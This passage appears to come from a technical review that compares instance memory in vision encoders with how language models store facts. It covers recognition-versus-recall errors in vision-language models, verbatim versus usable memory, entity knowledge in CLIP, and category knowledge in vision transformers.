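Min, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Find the Clue, Not the Scene*, reach a different conclusion about newer models that reason at length before answering. They gave four such models 1,257 questions about people, places and other entities shown in pictures. They then used another language model to classify each wrong answer and its reasoning by whether the tested model had mistaken the subject for something else.

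On average, 76.3% of the errors began with a misidentified subject. When the researchers replaced the picture with the subject's name, the models answered 84.9% of those questions correctly. So in most cases the models could recall the fact but had failed to identify the subject from the picture.

Venhoff and colleagues locate the failure in recall, while Min and colleagues locate it in recognition. Much of this difference comes from which errors each study counted. Venhoff and colleagues discarded every misidentified picture, so their results don't measure how often recognition fails. Min and colleagues counted all errors, and most were failures of recognition.

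The two studies also tested different models. A model that reasons at length usually writes down the subject's name, and Venhoff and colleagues found that this can restore its ability to recall the facts. Recall may have been a serious obstacle for older systems and a smaller one once reasoning became standard. But the studies used different questions, so comparing them does not measure this change directly.

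Min and colleagues also show that recognition doesn't depend on the encoder alone. They took questions that a model answered correctly only some of the time and interrupted its reasoning just before it named a wrong subject. Adding a distinctive detail, such as the keys that identify Saint Peter in paintings, raised the rate of correct identification by 13.3 points, compared with 2.1 points for a general description of the picture.

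The researchers chose these details because another language model could name the subject from a description of the detail alone. The link between keys and Saint Peter may therefore be in the language model, while the encoder only needs to register the keys. They also trained two models to look for such details, changing only the language model. Recognition of subjects that were not in this training improved by about 2 points on average. So even when a vision-language model names a person or building correctly, its encoder may not have stored that identity.

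## How closely does instance memory match a language model's stored facts?

An encoder's memory of one training image is more like a language model's ability to recite a passage than like its knowledge of a fact. A language model that knows a fact can usually answer a new question about it, but nearly all tests of image memory start from the training image itself. An encoder's knowledge of entities would be a closer counterpart to factual knowledge, but researchers have tested it much less. A limited search found no paper that directly argues for or against the comparison, although work on each kind of memory offers arguments on both sides.

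### What the two kinds of memory share

Image memory and stored facts both concern particular things. "Paris is the capital of France" is about one city and one country, and the link between a stretch of wet pavement and a red umbrella is about one photograph. No general rule predicts either of them. Someone who knew what usually appears on wet pavements still couldn't work out the colour of this umbrella. If a network gives the right answer and that answer isn't in its input, it must come from the weights.

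Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, define a fact in just this way. A network learns from examples x, each a list of d random numbers, and each example has a label of +1 or −1. Most labels follow a hidden rule:

$$y=\mathrm{sign}\left(\frac{w_\star\cdot x}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where w⋆ is a fixed list of numbers that the network never receives. A share ε of the examples have random labels instead, and these are the facts. The network isn't told which examples are which. It passes the "factual recall" test if it gives back the random label when the same example appears again.

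With 1,000 examples and ε = 0.2, about 200 labels are facts. A network that had learned only the rule would get about 100 of them right by chance, so only accuracy above 50% on these labels is evidence of memory. The déjà vu test uses a reference model to deal with the same problem.

By this definition, a dam hidden behind a patch of plain water is also a fact, because general regularities would lead to the wrong answer and the encoder leads to the right one. Farné and colleagues also built a version of the task from CIFAR-10 photographs and found that deeper networks could recall the exceptions with much less harm to their performance on the rule than simpler models with fixed features. But their recall test always presents the exact training example, so it can't distinguish recalling a fact from reciting a memorized passage.

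Instance memory and factual recall may also share a mechanism. Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, argues that factual recall in language models is one case of a mechanism all deep networks use, in which an active feature adds stored information to a layer's output. For example, in an image network that reads handwritten digits, a feature for circles could add support for 0, 6, 8 and 9.

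This shows that an image network could retrieve stored associations in the same way, but it does little to support the comparison with image memory. The description fits every layer of every network, and the digit example is about kinds of digit, not a particular image. The same arithmetic can also describe a layer that combines many inputs to detect a pattern, as Beckmann acknowledges. He proposes separating the two cases by how much of an output's total weight comes from a single input:

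$$CR_k=\frac{\max_i |w_{ik}|}{\sum_i |w_{ik}|}$$

Here w_ik is the weight from input i to output k. Weights of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 give a ratio of 0.9, which suggests recall, while ten equal weights give 0.1, which suggests combination. He leaves the measurement to future work.

### Reciting a passage and knowing a fact

The strongest objection to the comparison is that image memory matches a language model's memory for exact text rather than its memory for facts. *FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan et al., 2025) counts a passage as memorized verbatim if the model, given the beginning, reproduces the rest exactly. It counts a fact as memorized if the model can answer questions about it after seeing it only in documents. The déjà vu test is like the verbatim test because it uses one part of a training image to recover another part of the same image.

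A model can have verbatim memory with almost no usable knowledge. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, showed this with biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography had six sentences, giving details such as the person's birth date, university and employer. The experiment had three steps:

1. Train a language model from scratch on everyone's biographies.
2. Train it further on questions and answers about half of the people, so that it learns how to answer.
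3. Ask it the same kinds of question about the other half, whose biographies it has read.

When each person had one biography, the model could reproduce the text almost perfectly but could rarely answer the questions. Varying the text changed this:

| Biographies of each person | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| One text | 9.7 |
| Five wordings, with the sentences in the same order | 41 |
| One wording, with the sentences in five random orders | 70 |
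| Five wordings, with the sentences shuffled | 96.6 |

More reading did not help. A larger model that had gone through the single biographies 1,350 times still failed.

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to predict each detail from the model's internal state at different points in the text. With one biography per person, the classifiers could predict the employer only about 2% of the time until just before the text named it. The model had apparently linked the employer to all the preceding text, including the birth date and university. With five shuffled wordings, the classifiers could predict all six details almost perfectly as soon as the model had read the name. The single-biography model did better on birth dates, answering 33% of questions correctly, which fits this explanation because the birth date always came directly after the name.

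If image memory works as it did for the single biographies, an encoder may have linked the umbrella only to the exact pixels of the pavement. The visual counterpart of rewording a text would be a new photograph of the same scene. Cropping and recolouring one photograph is a weaker kind of variation. Allen-Zhu and Li think that cropping or recolouring images encourages a network to learn general features instead of memorizing, while rewriting a text helps it memorize facts in a form it can use.

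Kirchenbauer and colleagues also found that the two kinds of memory arise under different conditions. They trained some language models on documents about invented events, written in five styles including news articles and blog posts, and others on structured lists of the same details. The models trained on lists quickly memorized the text verbatim but improved least at answering questions.

This evidence is weaker than the biography results. There were far fewer lists than documents, so the models saw each list much more often during training, and this repetition may explain part of the difference. The models also improved on multiple-choice questions about events missing from their training documents, so some of their apparent knowledge may have come from learning what this kind of invented story tends to contain.

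More recent work keeps the distinction between reciting text and recalling facts. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) studies facts that a model can give without reproducing the original text, and varies the name used for the subject while keeping the fact the same. The weight-editing experiment by Merullo and colleagues nearly eliminated recitation but left most factual answers intact, which suggests that the two also differ inside the network. The same edit left logical reasoning at 95% to 106% of its original accuracy and arithmetic at 66% to 74%. Factual recall was between those two, so it lies somewhere between recited text and general skill.

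### How rote memory can become usable

Verbatim memory can sometimes turn into knowledge, so the objection is not decisive. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) trained language models on invented pairs, such as a person and that person's mother, joined only by a meaningless symbol. They then trained each model on ordinary questions about some of the pairs.

In the main experiment, a model memorized 100 pairs for each of five relations. After one pass through questions about half of the pairs, it correctly answered 76% of questions about the other half. Stronger rote memory led to better results. In a test on authors, a model that went through the pairs three times before the questions later answered 35% of newly worded questions correctly, compared with 98% for a model that went through them 20 times.

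Two differences between the experiments may explain why this result seems to conflict with the biography result. Wu, Das and colleagues used models that had already learned ordinary language, and they placed each answer directly after the name and the symbol. The biography models learned only from biographies, where most details came several sentences after the name. Verbatim memory may therefore become usable when the network has linked it to a cue that appears in later questions.

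Allen-Zhu and Li also made facts available without varied wording. When they mixed questions about half of the people into training from the start, the model correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the others, even though each person had only one biography.

The table of biographies also shows that shuffling the sentences of a single text raised accuracy to 70% with no new wording. Random crops similarly present the parts of a photograph in many different combinations. Training on crops could therefore link the umbrella to several parts of the scene, which might make the memory less dependent on one exact cue. This is speculative because no experiment has compared the two kinds of variation.

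Even so, the biographies of one person all contain the same name, which lets the model link the details to it, whereas photographs of the Eiffel Tower may not share a single identical patch. An encoder trained without captions would have to recognise that the photographs show the same tower before it could connect what it learned from each. Captions supply the name, which may be why the best evidence of entity knowledge comes from CLIP.

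### Five properties compared

| Property | Image memory | Entity knowledge | Language-model facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerates a changed cue | Across altered copies of one picture | Across photographs of a person in CLIP; untested with images alone | Across many rewordings |
| Links distinct items | Background and object, with no choice of relation | Face and name in CLIP | Subject, relation and object |
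| Used by the model itself | Little evidence after training | In systems with a language model attached | To write answers |
| Reused in other tasks | Disputed | Some evidence in models trained with captions | Yes, but partly through different weights |
| Depends on how often the item was seen | Stronger with repetition | Stronger with more captioned pictures | Usually stronger for common subjects |

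Language models usually, but not always, recall facts equally well when a question is reworded. Calderon and colleagues compared questions that stayed close to Wikipedia's wording with more natural versions and found no significant difference in 104 statistical tests. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave models statements that contradicted what they had learned, for example about a country's capital. Changing only the wording of the question could shift how often a model relied on its memory by up to 80 percentage points. This result shows whether a model uses its memory or the supplied statement when they conflict, so it doesn't show that the fact was missing.

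Image memory has passed only a mild version of this test. SSLMem still detects it when the altered copies include rotations that training did not use, but they are copies of the same photograph. A stricter test could use different photographs. *User-Level Membership Inference Attack against Metric Embedding Learning* (2022) describes how someone could use other pictures of a person to find out whether any picture of that person was in the training data. However, the networks it covers are trained to place pictures of the same person together, which self-supervised encoders are not.

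**Subject, relation and object.** A language model's answer should depend on the relation as well as the subject, so asking for the tower's architect and asking for its height should produce different answers. In the experiment by Wu, Das and colleagues, after rote training, the model gave the correct answer a high probability when it received the name and the symbol for the relation, but a probability near zero with the name alone.

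A vision encoder has no input for specifying a relation. It gives a patch of pavement the same embedding whether the tester wants to know the hidden object, its colour or its position, and the tester's choice of labels determines which of these is tested. Image memory seems to store only one relation, that two things appeared in the same picture. Entity knowledge isn't necessarily closer to a stored fact, because identifying the Eiffel Tower supplies only the fact's subject.

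A language model uses its stored facts when it writes an answer. A view-matching encoder can use the link between the water and the dam to reduce its loss during training. After training with VICReg, however, users discard the part of the network where the déjà vu effect appears.

Knowledge of entities has a clearer use in systems that attach a language model to an encoder. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Expanding the Boundaries of Vision Prior Knowledge in Multi-modal Large Language Models*, measured what an encoder knows about an entity by comparing its picture with the names of thousands of candidates. If three other names match the picture better than the correct one, the entity has rank 4. They average the rank over all m pictures of an entity e:

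$$\mathrm{Rank}_e=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathrm{rank}\big(\phi(I_e^{(j)},T_e)\big)$$

where φ is the similarity between a picture I and a text T. They then asked the whole system questions about the pictures, keeping only those that its language model could answer when given the name.

With CLIP as the encoder, accuracy was lower for entities ranked beyond 3,000 than for those ranked under 500, by 87% with one language model, 100% with another and 21% with a third. Every language model knew the answers, so poor recognition of the picture is a likely cause, but the 21% figure suggests that some language models can work with much less help from the encoder. The ranking is also an imperfect measure of entity knowledge. A name with "bridge" in it may rank higher simply because the encoder recognises bridges. The method also cannot test DINO or any other encoder without a matching text encoder.

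*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) finds that language models rely on different weights to recall the same fact in different tasks. A model may therefore be able to use a fact in several ways because it has stored it in several ways. This narrows the gap with image memory, since both language models and image encoders can fail to use what they have stored on a new task. But successful reuse is still much easier to show in language models. Removing memorized images from an MAE's training set reduced its accuracy on other tasks, but the images may have been useful for training whether or not the model memorized them.

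**How often the item was seen.** A fact's popularity affects whether a language model can recall it more than whether the model has stored it. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most visited fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the least visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones. Without extended reasoning, it could recall 84.6% of the stored popular facts but only 63.3% of the stored rare ones. Min and colleagues cite a similar pattern for pictures in the World-VQA benchmark, where vision-language models are worse at recognising rarer entities.

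Fouilhé and colleagues confirmed that most language models rely more on memory for common entities, but they did not find this effect in two of the larger models they tested, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B.

Training a vision model repeatedly on the same photograph strengthens its memory of that photograph, but adding similar photographs makes the original less likely to be strongly memorized, at least as measured by SSLMem. By contrast, a language model usually recalls facts about a person better when it has trained on more documents about them. CLIP's knowledge of entities follows the language-model pattern, since it identified more people in the face test as the number of captioned pictures rose.

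### Knowledge of kinds as a rival

Besides image memory and entity knowledge, an encoder's knowledge of categories is another possible counterpart to a language model's stored facts. It is more robust and reusable than the encoder's memory of single images, and researchers sometimes describe it as knowledge in the ordinary sense. *Seeing What Tastes Good* (2025) used linear probes to test how well different models represent the attributes of concepts. The self-supervised encoder Swin-V2, and to a lesser extent DINOv2, had learned a large amount about these attributes, comparable to modern language models.

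Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, looked for such knowledge inside vision transformers. They trained an additional network to imitate the fully connected layers using a limited number of active features, each intended to represent one concept. They then calculated how strongly each concept s promotes a later concept t:

$$\hat w_{s\to t}=P(s\text{ and }t\text{ both active})\,\Big\langle\sum_{l}W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{s,l},\,W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{t}\Big\rangle$$

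The second part compares what concept s adds to the layers between s and t with what concept t responds to. A typical chain might run from fur texture to a four-legged animal to a dog. To check that the network relies on these links, the researchers replaced the activity of the ten most strongly linked concepts with its average and measured accuracy on 50 ImageNet classes.

| Model | Unchanged (%) | Ten random concepts suppressed (%) | Ten most strongly linked concepts suppressed (%) |
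|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 60 | 66 | 22 |
| DINO | 76 | 73 | 62 |
| Supervised | 70 | 66 | 44 |

The results for CLIP and the supervised network are good evidence that the links contribute to classification. The evidence for DINO is weaker because its accuracy was 11 points lower than with random concepts suppressed, and random suppression unexpectedly raised CLIP's accuracy by 6 points in the same experiment.

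Category knowledge therefore does better than image memory on most of the five properties. It works on new photographs, connects different concepts and helps with many tasks. But it isn't about particular things, and it isn't arbitrary in the same way. Thousands of photographs show that dogs have fur, so an encoder could train without any one of them and still learn the connection, whereas it couldn't work out the capital of France from any number of photographs of other cities.

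Language models also have knowledge of kinds. For example, they know that cats see better in the dark than people do, which is one of the facts Kirchenbauer and colleagues use as examples. An encoder's category knowledge is a reasonable counterpart to this knowledge of kinds, but not to knowledge about particular things such as Paris or the Eiffel Tower.

Co-occurrence patterns, such as water appearing with waterbirds, are a poorer match for stored facts. They most closely resemble a language model's educated guesses. Careful studies of factual recall exclude such guesses, just as the déjà vu test subtracts what a reference model can infer.

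Gjølbye and colleagues found a link in DINOv3 between the printed names of countries and those of their capitals. This link falls between these categories because it could come from names that often appear together and still concern two particular places. Much of the information a language model stores about Paris must also come from words that repeatedly appear together.
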